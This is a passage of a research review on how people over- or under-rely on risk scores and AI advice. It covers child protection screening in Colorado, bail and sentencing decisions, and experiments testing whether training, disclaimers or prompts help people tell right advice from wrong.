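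The tool also predicts removal, so using removal as the standard for a correct decision favours the tool. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, lead a research programme on risk models of this kind.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) judged decisions against a standard that did not come from a child protection agency. Their trial, which ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate each family. For randomly chosen families, they could also consult a removal-risk score like Allegheny's. The score used past child welfare records but not the new allegation. Using it was optional, but teams recorded it in at least 73% of the discussions in which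 it was available.

The researchers then tracked the children in statewide hospital records. Their harm index averages six measures that earlier research had linked to maltreatment: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries and confirmed maltreatment. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

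| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 (the reference point) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points (−60%) | 0.004 |

All six measures moved in the right direction. When a score was due but failed to load, the children did about as well as those in the control group, which suggests the score made the difference. But the main result barely reaches statistical significance. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. Of several alternative methods, the one with the weakest result gives a p of 0.100. They found no clear change in removals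 or repeat reports, and the trial was far too small to detect a modest change in removals.

The social workers did not follow the tool closely. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the tool, and in both cases high-scoring children were hardly more likely to be investigated than low-scoring ones. An earlier draft reported that the tool made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared once the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to an overflow group that did not consult the tool.

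A researcher who measured only agreement would have concluded that the tool had no effect. Grimon and Mills offer several reasons why outcomes could improve anyway. The law ties an investigation to the current allegation, which the score leaves out. Many high-scoring families were also well known to the agency. Within the past year, investigators had visited 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

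A more general reason is that the score estimates how much danger a child is in, while the team needs to know how much an investigation would help. Suppose an investigation would cut one child's risk of serious harm from 40% to 38% and another's from 15% to 8%. The first child should have the higher score, but the second would benefit more from an investigation.

The evidence suggests the teams did choose better with the tool. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when they had the tool (significant only at the 10% level). Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6% in the control group. Teams with the tool also mentioned siblings, custody and the difference between past and present events more often in their notes. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases,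 such as those in which the notes recorded uncertainty.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them focus on what was new. This explanation fits the evidence, but they cannot rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well.

They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, with the county investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favour the tool, social workers using the score still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate therefore doesn't support forcing staff to follow the score, though it also doesn't prove that their overrides improve on it.

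### Caseworkers' discussions

The trial provides only indirect evidence of the reasoning behind its results. Martin Eiermann, Christopher Wildeman and colleagues analysed the transcripts introduced in the first section, which come from Douglas, another Colorado county. They cover 41 meetings and 207 reports, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Some teams, chosen at random, could see the score.

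A score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker reconsidered some cuts that nobody had fully explained. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, the child already had an open report and the team had seen no need for another. When they saw a score of 20, they alerted the colleagues handling the first report.

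When a score conflicted with their judgment, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool. One team decided not to investigate a report of neglect that scored 19. A caseworker argued that the score was inflated because the child was not malnourished and had soap, though only in small pieces. Caseworkers never questioned a score that matched their judgment. This one-sided scrutiny is a bad sign regardless of whether the individual decisions were right, because a score can also match a team's mistaken judgment.

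The score seems to have had less influence here than in the trial, perhaps partly because of when teams saw it. In Douglas County, teams discussed the case and reached a view before they looked at the score. In the trial, they heard the allegation, looked at the score and then deliberated. As noted in the first section, people who have already committed to an answer tend to keep it.

The transcripts do not record what later happened to the children, so they cannot show whether the teams were right to reject the scores. They also come from one county in the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The recordings were part of a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, which found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial had too little statistical power to detect effects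 on later outcomes, because COVID-19 disrupted it and its method of random assignment let families switch groups when someone reported them again.

### Judges and risk scores

The evidence against overrides is stronger in the courts. In the most direct test, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less strongly to striking details.

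The Colorado trial does not contradict this. Grimon and Mills mainly compared people who had a tool with people who did not, whereas the bail study compared overrides with the algorithm's own choices. A tool can improve people's decisions even if overriding it less would improve them further.

The settings differ too. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which was highly relevant, and they knew the tool had left it out. A judge's extra information may be less useful. Grimon and Mills suggest that people add most when they have useful information that the tool lacks, and that deciding in a group may also have helped the Colorado teams.

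Overrides can also differ by race. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Alex Albright (2019) studied bail in Kentucky, where the state recommended the same treatment for Black and White defendants with the same low or moderate risk level. Racial disparities within these risk levels still grew. According to Cheng and Chouldechova's summary, judges in counties with a larger White population were more likely to accept the recommendation to release low-risk defendants. Judges also overrode the recommendation against money bail more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the racial gap narrowed, although officials there could also override a default.

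Some overrides reflect a disagreement about goals. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges who received risk scores gave longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend.

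If decisions are judged only by whether people reoffend, these overrides are under-reliance, but they may reflect the view, discussed in the previous section, that young people are less culpable. Judges' leniency toward young people limited what the tool could do for public safety, because age is its main input and one of the best predictors of reoffending.

Judges can also be better at correcting one kind of faulty advice than another. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study in which human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. In Allegheny County, staff corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. So an average correction rate can hide large differences in how often people catch each kind of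 mistake.

### What outcomes add to agreement rates

An agreement rate counts every acceptance the same, whether the advice was right, wrong or accepted under pressure. Later outcomes can distinguish these cases, but they are much more informative when officials did not intervene.

| | Officials do not investigate or jail | Officials investigate or jail |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | They rejected the advice. Frequent harm afterwards points to under-reliance. | They accepted the advice. Over-reliance is hard to see, because the intervention may have prevented harm. |
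| **Low score** | They accepted the advice. Frequent harm afterwards points to over-reliance. | They rejected the advice. Under-reliance is hard to see, for the same reason. |

The left-hand column still needs a comparison, because some harm will follow even sound decisions. The Colorado trial offers one for children with the highest score, 20. In the control group, the children whom teams chose not to investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1. Teams investigated high-scoring children about as often in both groups, so seeing the score barely changed how often they agreed with the tool, but it did change which children they left uninvestigated. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.070), but it is evidence that under-reliance became less harmful, which an agreement rate could not have shown.

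The right-hand column requires some other source of variation. The Allegheny fault let researchers compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, and so identify where staff accepted mistaken high scores. The bail studies compared strict and lenient judges, as explained in the previous section. Both methods can show that a court or an office overrides too often or at the wrong times, but not that a judge or screener was wrong about a particular case.

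## Why do people accept wrong advice, and does training prevent it?

Allegheny's screeners accepted more than half of the high-risk labels that appeared by mistake, and some staff said they felt pressure to follow the tool. But people also accept wrong advice in experiments where nobody monitors their overrides. Researchers have found several other causes, and training that addresses one may not address the others.

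### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because they decide that checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 online workers, most of whom solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of them. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

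Without the highlighted route, participants accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. A written route ("left, up, right") was tedious to trace, and participants who had one over-relied about as much as those who had no explanation. Participants also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

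In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely accept advice they know to be wrong, and that those who accept wrong advice usually haven't checked it.

Explanations may have failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because, as Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, checking them often took as much effort as doing the task. For example, a participant who wanted to check an AI's calorie estimate for a meal had to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

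The maze experiments measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. In the largest mazes, highlighting also raised overall accuracy, so participants probably did not start rejecting much more of the right advice. There is no similar evidence for the bonus, which may have made people warier of right and wrong suggestions alike.

### Advice seen first, and time pressure

People who see advice before forming a view may anchor on it (see the first section). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology staff, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen.

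In a statistical model of the second round, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. They cite research suggesting that a weight of about a half is generally sensible when the advice is independent of one's own estimate. People's answers also shifted towards poor AI estimates, though less strongly than towards good ones, and this is better evidence of a problem.

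The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. Participants switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and making a new one in 38. Their average error still fell with the AI's help, from about 14 percentage points to 12.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful switches as an automation bias rate of 7%, but this is a share of all assessments and can't be compared with an over-reliance rate. The AI may not have caused all of the switches, because pathologists' estimates vary a good deal and no group repeated the task without it. The researchers counted how often correct advice changed people's minds but did not report an under-reliance rate.

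Participants had only ten seconds for half of the images. Harmful switches were equally common with and without the time limit, at 19 out of 280 in each condition. But the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, and participants generally moved further towards the AI's estimate when they were rushed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

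### Fluent explanations and missing knowledge

Chatbots can make wrong advice sound authoritative. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several features that may discourage people from checking the advice, including a confident tone, citations and a tendency to agree with the user. The paper mentions lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented.

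*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluency increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. An experiment that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 comes closer to a direct test. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Among laypeople, explanations written by a language model improved accuracy the most when the AI was right (about 13%) and reduced it the most when the AI was wrong (about 21%).

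If those figures are percentage points, laypeople would still benefit on average from a tool that was right more than about 62% of the time. But we would expect both a gain from right advice and a loss from wrong advice if the explanations only made people more willing to follow the tool. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research on clinicians. Nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

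The physicians in the skin experiment were as accurate with wrong advice as without it. Medical students, who had much less practical experience, deferred to wrong advice more often. Xu suggests that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas novices may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that more experienced pathology staff gave the AI less weight.

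Experience did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. They deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, especially if the answer came with an explanation.

These results suggest a limit to what a course about AI can achieve. A student may learn that chatbots state falsehoods confidently but still not know enough dermatology to recognise a false answer.

### Complacency after good advice

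If a tool is nearly always right, most checks find no errors, and people may stop making them. Researchers call this complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that it arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

A run of good advice could therefore make the next mistake harder to catch. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment began with such a run, but every radiologist saw it, so the experiment can't show how much the run contributed to later errors.

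People can also become too confident in a tool without learning whether its advice was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* reports three randomised experiments by Lu and Yin in which participants got little information about a model's performance. How often the model agreed with them on cases where they felt sure of the answer influenced whether they relied on it. Such agreement is a reasonable clue to the model's accuracy, but a model that does well on easy cases may be much less reliable on hard ones, where people most need help.

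### Letting trainees see the tool fail

An obvious remedy for complacency is to let people experience a tool's failures during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who operated a simulated process control system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others were only told that it might fail.

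Participants who had experienced the missed faults later monitored the system more carefully and made fewer errors of omission. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

The training seems to have taught people about the particular failure they had seen. This interpretation fits a related experiment from the same Berlin laboratory, in which trainees exposed to occasional wrong diagnoses afterwards checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. A course for child protection screeners might therefore need to include both scores that are too high and scores that are too low.

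Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The missed-fault experiment is consistent with that, but a moderate benefit could easily go undetected with only 24 participants. The experiment mainly measured checking, errors of omission and errors of commission. These measures don't show whether trainees also began to reject correct diagnoses, or spent so long checking them that the aid was no longer worth having.

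### Warnings and tutorials about unfamiliar cases

A tool may work well on cases like those in its training data and badly on others. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that users often have to make decisions about such unfamiliar cases. A model trained on house prices in one city, for example, may give poor estimates in another.

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested whether short tutorials help people with this problem. In a 2021 experiment, they had found that people relied on a model more when a case was unlike its training data. A warning that the model might do worse on such cases reduced over-reliance, but charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

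In the later experiment, an interactive tutorial about the specific model led participants who were good at the task to rely less on the model in cases where they could outperform it, but participants who were poor at the task did not change. This fits the evidence from dermatology, since a person who learns to doubt a model still needs a better answer of their own. The result doesn't show how much correct advice the better participants rejected.

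### Making people think before they accept

Other researchers have tried to interrupt quick acceptance at the moment of decision with methods they call cognitive forcing, such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several of these methods in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, the methods reduced over-reliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. Participants did best with the designs they least liked and trusted.

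Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six ways of supporting decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Their 108 participants answered each of 20 questions three times: alone, with an AI's suggestion, and with the suggestion plus one of the six kinds of support. Showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Questions designed to make people reflect on the suggestion did not significantly improve it (p = 0.302), and neither did asking people to enter their own confidence (p = 0.674).

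People can use a confidence score to decide which suggestions to doubt, while a prompt to reflect only encourages them to think harder. That may explain the difference, but only 18 participants received each kind of support, too few for a firm comparison.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on AI. They did not calculate an under-reliance rate, but their counts for the first two stages make it possible to do so:

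| AI's suggestion | Initial answer | Right after seeing the suggestion | Wrong after seeing the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,131 | 62 |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | 281 |
| Wrong | Right | 109 | 94 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19 | 264 |

When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, their final answer was wrong in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, their final answer was still wrong in 281 of 481 cases (58%). By these relative measures, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, and it accounted for three times as many wrong answers.

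Participants gave 1,396 right answers alone and 1,459 with the AI's suggestions. The AI was right 1,674 times, so they would have done much better by accepting every suggestion. These counts were recorded before participants received any of the six kinds of support, so they do not show whether cognitive forcing changed the rate of over-reliance or under-reliance.

### A two-hour workshop

A broader approach is to teach people about chatbots in general. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They also practised judging whether a prompt was likely to get a good answer, evaluating the response and deciding whether to revise the prompt or ask further questions. The other 40 had no workshop.

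Two days later, the workshop group solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The control group completed the same session. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half the prompts were good, and half left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Control group | Workshop group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
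| Accepted good prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average discernment between prompts (d′) | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Clerc and colleagues found that the workshop group accepted significantly fewer incomplete prompts. It also accepted slightly fewer good prompts, but that difference was not significant. If the suggested prompts count as advice, the workshop group's over-reliance was 15 percentage points lower and its under-reliance was about 5 points higher.

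That may reflect better judgement, but the difference in d′ was not significant (p = 0.150), and each pupil saw only three prompts of each kind, which makes individual d′ scores very imprecise. The overall acceptance rates give a c of about −0.62 for the control group and −0.35 for the workshop group, which also suggests more caution, but Clerc and colleagues' own measure of response bias showed no significant difference. The workshop may therefore have improved discernment, increased caution or done both.

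Other results are more encouraging. The workshop group's judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct were more closely related to the quality of the prompts than the control group's were. Control pupils also scored about four points lower on problems where they had replaced a good prompt than on those where they had accepted one, while workshop pupils scored no lower. The workshop pupils seem to have learned when to be suspicious and how to write a usable replacement.

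The groups may have differed from the start because the researchers assigned whole classes by the school timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Accepting a poor prompt is different from accepting a wrong answer, since a pupil can still notice that the answer is inadequate and ask again. A test after two days does not show whether the habits last.

### Trained clinicians and wrong advice

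Medical students and doctors know more about their subject than schoolchildren do, so a course on AI has more knowledge to build on. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot built into the exercise and then ranked the diagnoses again.

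Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less so. Overall accuracy rose, mostly among students who had done badly at first. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that they noticed its influence but couldn't reliably tell whether it had helped.

The lecture may have prevented some mistakes, but every student attended it, so there is no comparison group. The results also don't reveal under-reliance, because the 94 students whose accuracy did not change could include some who ignored bad suggestions and others who ignored good ones.

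A randomised trial in Pakistan tested doctors with much more training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

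| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 percentage points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 percentage points |

Both differences were statistically significant. They are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups of doctors did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

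The trial shows that doctors can still be affected by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The course may still have helped, because untrained doctors might have lost even more. The trial also had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether the doctors who received wrong advice did worse than they would have alone or only missed the help that right advice gave the others. Errors in half of the cases are useful for an experiment, but the average loss would be smaller with a tool that was wrong less often.

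The trial's main results do not include an under-reliance rate, though the error-free group gives some idea of it. Doctors in that group chose the wrong first diagnosis in 9.5% of cases, even though right advice was available each time. They may have rejected the advice in some of those cases and never looked at it in others. To measure the effect of the 20 hours of training, researchers would need to give the same mixture of right and wrong advice to doctors who had not taken the course, and count both kinds of error in each group.

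## Does teaching caution make people reject right advice?

Few of the training studies in the previous section counted how often trainees later rejected right advice. A handful of other experiments have measured both errors after a lesson, a warning or an exercise. In most of them, people followed the tool less overall, but there is much less evidence that they got better at spotting its mistakes.

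### A short text about ChatGPT

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) studied 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Everyone read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. Nineteen, chosen at random, also read about how it predicts the next word, how to write prompts, what mistakes it makes and how to check its answers. They spent about three and a half minutes longer reading than the others.

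The pupils then tried eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of a ChatGPT solution, and four of the eight solutions were right. Pupils first chose whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they picked one of four other answers.

| | Introduction only | Full text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 55.9% | 48.7% | −7.2 points (not significant) |
| Under-reliance | 19.1% | 36.8% | +17.7 points (p = 0.025) |

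Pupils who had read the full text made the right choice about ChatGPT's answer 57% of the time, compared with about 63% for the others.

The sample is too small to support the paper's title. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so the text may have reduced over-reliance substantially. The interval for under-reliance is from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils for reading the full text in under 30 seconds. All five were in the same group, so the pupils who remained in it may have been more careful than the comparison group.

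The text the pupils read helps explain the rise in under-reliance. It listed mathematical and logical reasoning among ChatGPT's weaknesses, gave an example from the same puzzle archive as the test, and described ChatGPT's errors as unpredictable. A pupil who believed all this had reason to doubt all eight solutions equally. Most of the text's tips, such as rephrasing the question, could not be applied to a screenshot.

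Pupils could still have read ChatGPT's working, which contained glaring mistakes. In one solution, it calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted the answer anyway.

Rejecting a wrong answer did not help pupils much either. Of the 69 times they did so, they then found the right answer only 22 times (32%), not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The design may also exaggerate under-reliance. A pupil who declined ChatGPT's answer may have wanted to solve the puzzle alone, and the full text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking. But the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options, so anyone who declined a right answer could not solve the puzzle.

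Puppart and Aru doubt that the text caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because that should have reduced over-reliance too. However, over-reliance did fall slightly, and the study was too small to rule out the larger fall that general aversion would predict. Another result also looks like general aversion. Pupils who took longer over their first choice accepted less wrong advice (a correlation of −0.41) but also rejected more right advice (0.35). Some of them, though, may have taken longer because they had already decided to solve the puzzle themselves.

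Half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, which makes caution look better than it would with a more accurate tool. If the pupils had behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, those who read only the introduction would have made about 23 wrong choices per 100 puzzles, and those who read the full text about 38.

### Three ways to present the same advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a much larger experiment with 400 online workers in the United States. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They gave an initial answer, saw advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

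One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. The other three groups each saw a modified version:

- **Disclaimer:** a sentence at the end asked people to verify the information, because the chatbot might not know their full situation.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked the words the model had been less sure of when it wrote them.
- **Implied answer:** the advice gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it supported.

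In the table, people counted as relying on the advice about the jars if they moved more than halfway towards it. An asterisk marks a significant difference from unmodified advice.

| | Law test: over-reliance | Law test: under-reliance | Jars: over-reliance | Jars: under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38%* | 48% | 58% | 20% |
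| Implied answer | 37%* | 42% | 45%* | 55% |

Over-reliance was lower with every modification in both tasks, but under-reliance was higher in four of the six comparisons. Bo and colleagues conclude that the modifications generally reduced reliance without making it more appropriate. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task.

The implied answer raised under-reliance the most. With the jars, people had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves, and many seem to have ignored the advice instead. Under-reliance rose from 20% to 55%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.17 for this rise, which is hard to believe for such a large difference and may be a misprint. At the loosest cut-off, where any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%, which is clearly significant.

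Highlighting may have failed to improve judgement because it marked the model's uncertainty about wording rather than about truth. A model can have low confidence in how it phrases a true statement and high confidence in a false one. The researchers did not tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words.

The disclaimer on the law test is the exception, because both over-reliance and under-reliance fell. Neither fall was significant on its own, but the ratio of the rate of following right advice to the rate of following wrong advice rose significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). More caution alone can raise this ratio, but it would also have raised under-reliance, which fell here. If the result is real, people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

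Changes in participants' confidence give some further support. Across all four groups, law-test participants gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after making the right decision. But participants who saw the disclaimer and followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.04), so they seem to have had some sense of which advice was doubtful.

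The result still needs repeating. It is based on two questions, and the paper's main table contains 36 comparisons with unmodified advice, so a p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The improvement also didn't carry over to the jars, where people who saw the disclaimer gave the advice significantly less weight (p = 0.03). The only significant change in either error rate was a fall in over-reliance from 32% to 21% at the strictest cut-off, where people had to adopt the advice almost completely to count as relying on it. Under-reliance rose from 53% to 61% at the same cut-off, but not significantly.

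The definition of over-reliance also differs from some earlier ones. On the law test, someone who switched from one wrong answer to another counted as over-relying, even though the switch didn't lower their score. Only 36% of initial answers were right, which left many opportunities for such switches.

### An exercise in finding the tool's mistakes

Trainees might learn more from finding a tool's mistakes themselves than from reading about them. *To Err Is AI!* describes an experiment in which 234 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They judged ten reviews, worked through eight more and then judged another ten. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten. It highlighted the words that influenced its prediction, and participants gave an initial answer before they saw its advice.

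For three of the four groups, the middle eight reviews were a "debugging" exercise. Participants corrected the highlights, decided whether the AI's prediction was right and then learned what they had missed. The AI was wrong about four of the eight reviews. One debugging group saw the AI's failures first, another saw its successes first, and the third saw them in a random order. The control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

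| | All exercise groups: before | All exercise groups: after | Failures first: before | Failures first: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 36% | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Under-reliance | 62% | 70% | 57% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

Participants rejected more right advice, accepted slightly more wrong advice and became significantly less accurate, although the researchers had hoped for more appropriate reliance. Under-reliance rose most in the group that saw the failures first, which the researchers attribute to a bad first impression.

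But the exercise may not have caused these changes. The exercise groups did not differ significantly from the control group, and the three orders did not differ significantly from one another. People may have grown tired or more attached to their own answers, since the study took 51 minutes on average. The over-reliance figures are also rough, because each set of ten reviews contained only two wrong predictions.

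Even so, the exercise was a poor match for these participants' problem. Before it began, they switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was wrong (36%) as when it was right (38%), so they had almost no discernment. The exercise groups also underestimated the AI, estimating that it had been right about six of the first ten reviews when it had been right about eight. They would have reached 80% accuracy by accepting every prediction.

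An exercise in which the AI fails half the time was unlikely to correct that underestimate. It does not seem to have lowered people's opinion of the AI much either, since their estimates barely changed afterwards. *To Err Is AI!* recommends that training show a tool's strengths as well as its weaknesses and avoid starting with its failures. That seems sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly, because the results did not differ significantly between the three orders.

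### Questions about an AI's plan

Chatbots increasingly write a plan before they produce a document, so a user can check the approach as well as the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find mistakes in it. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying meeting minutes. The researchers had put a mistake in three of the plans. One had a wrong step, one was missing a step and one had irrelevant steps.

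One group answered questions about the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work. Accepting a flawed plan or draft counted as over-reliance, and rejecting a sound one counted as under-reliance.

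The group asked about assumptions had the lowest rates of both errors. But the only significant difference in either rate was that this group over-relied less than the group asked what would happen if a step failed (p = 0.008). It did not do significantly better than the group asked no questions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that one kind of question works better than another than that asking questions helps at all.

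People were poor judges of which questions worked. They rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either set alone, but using both did not significantly reduce either error.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. It appears to contradict their main result, because the group asked about assumptions has the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the group that answered no questions. The regression also reverses the results for the tasks, so that people appear more accurate on plans with mistakes, when the main results showed them to be less accurate. The researchers may have mistakenly counted wrong judgements instead of right ones in the regression, which would explain both reversals.

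If so, the regression supports the questions about assumptions more strongly than the main analysis does. But the paper gives conflicting p-values (0.002 and 0.33) for the comparison between this group and the group that answered no questions, so the regression is weak evidence either way.

Asking about assumptions may help because it points people to a particular step instead of making them suspicious of the whole document. In interviews with 12 other participants, one person who had not known where to start used the questions to find a step that relied on information the AI did not have. However, the researchers had used GPT-4o to write possible assumptions for people to choose from, and some may have served as hints. Nobody tested whether people kept looking for assumptions once the questions were removed.

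### When do both errors fall?

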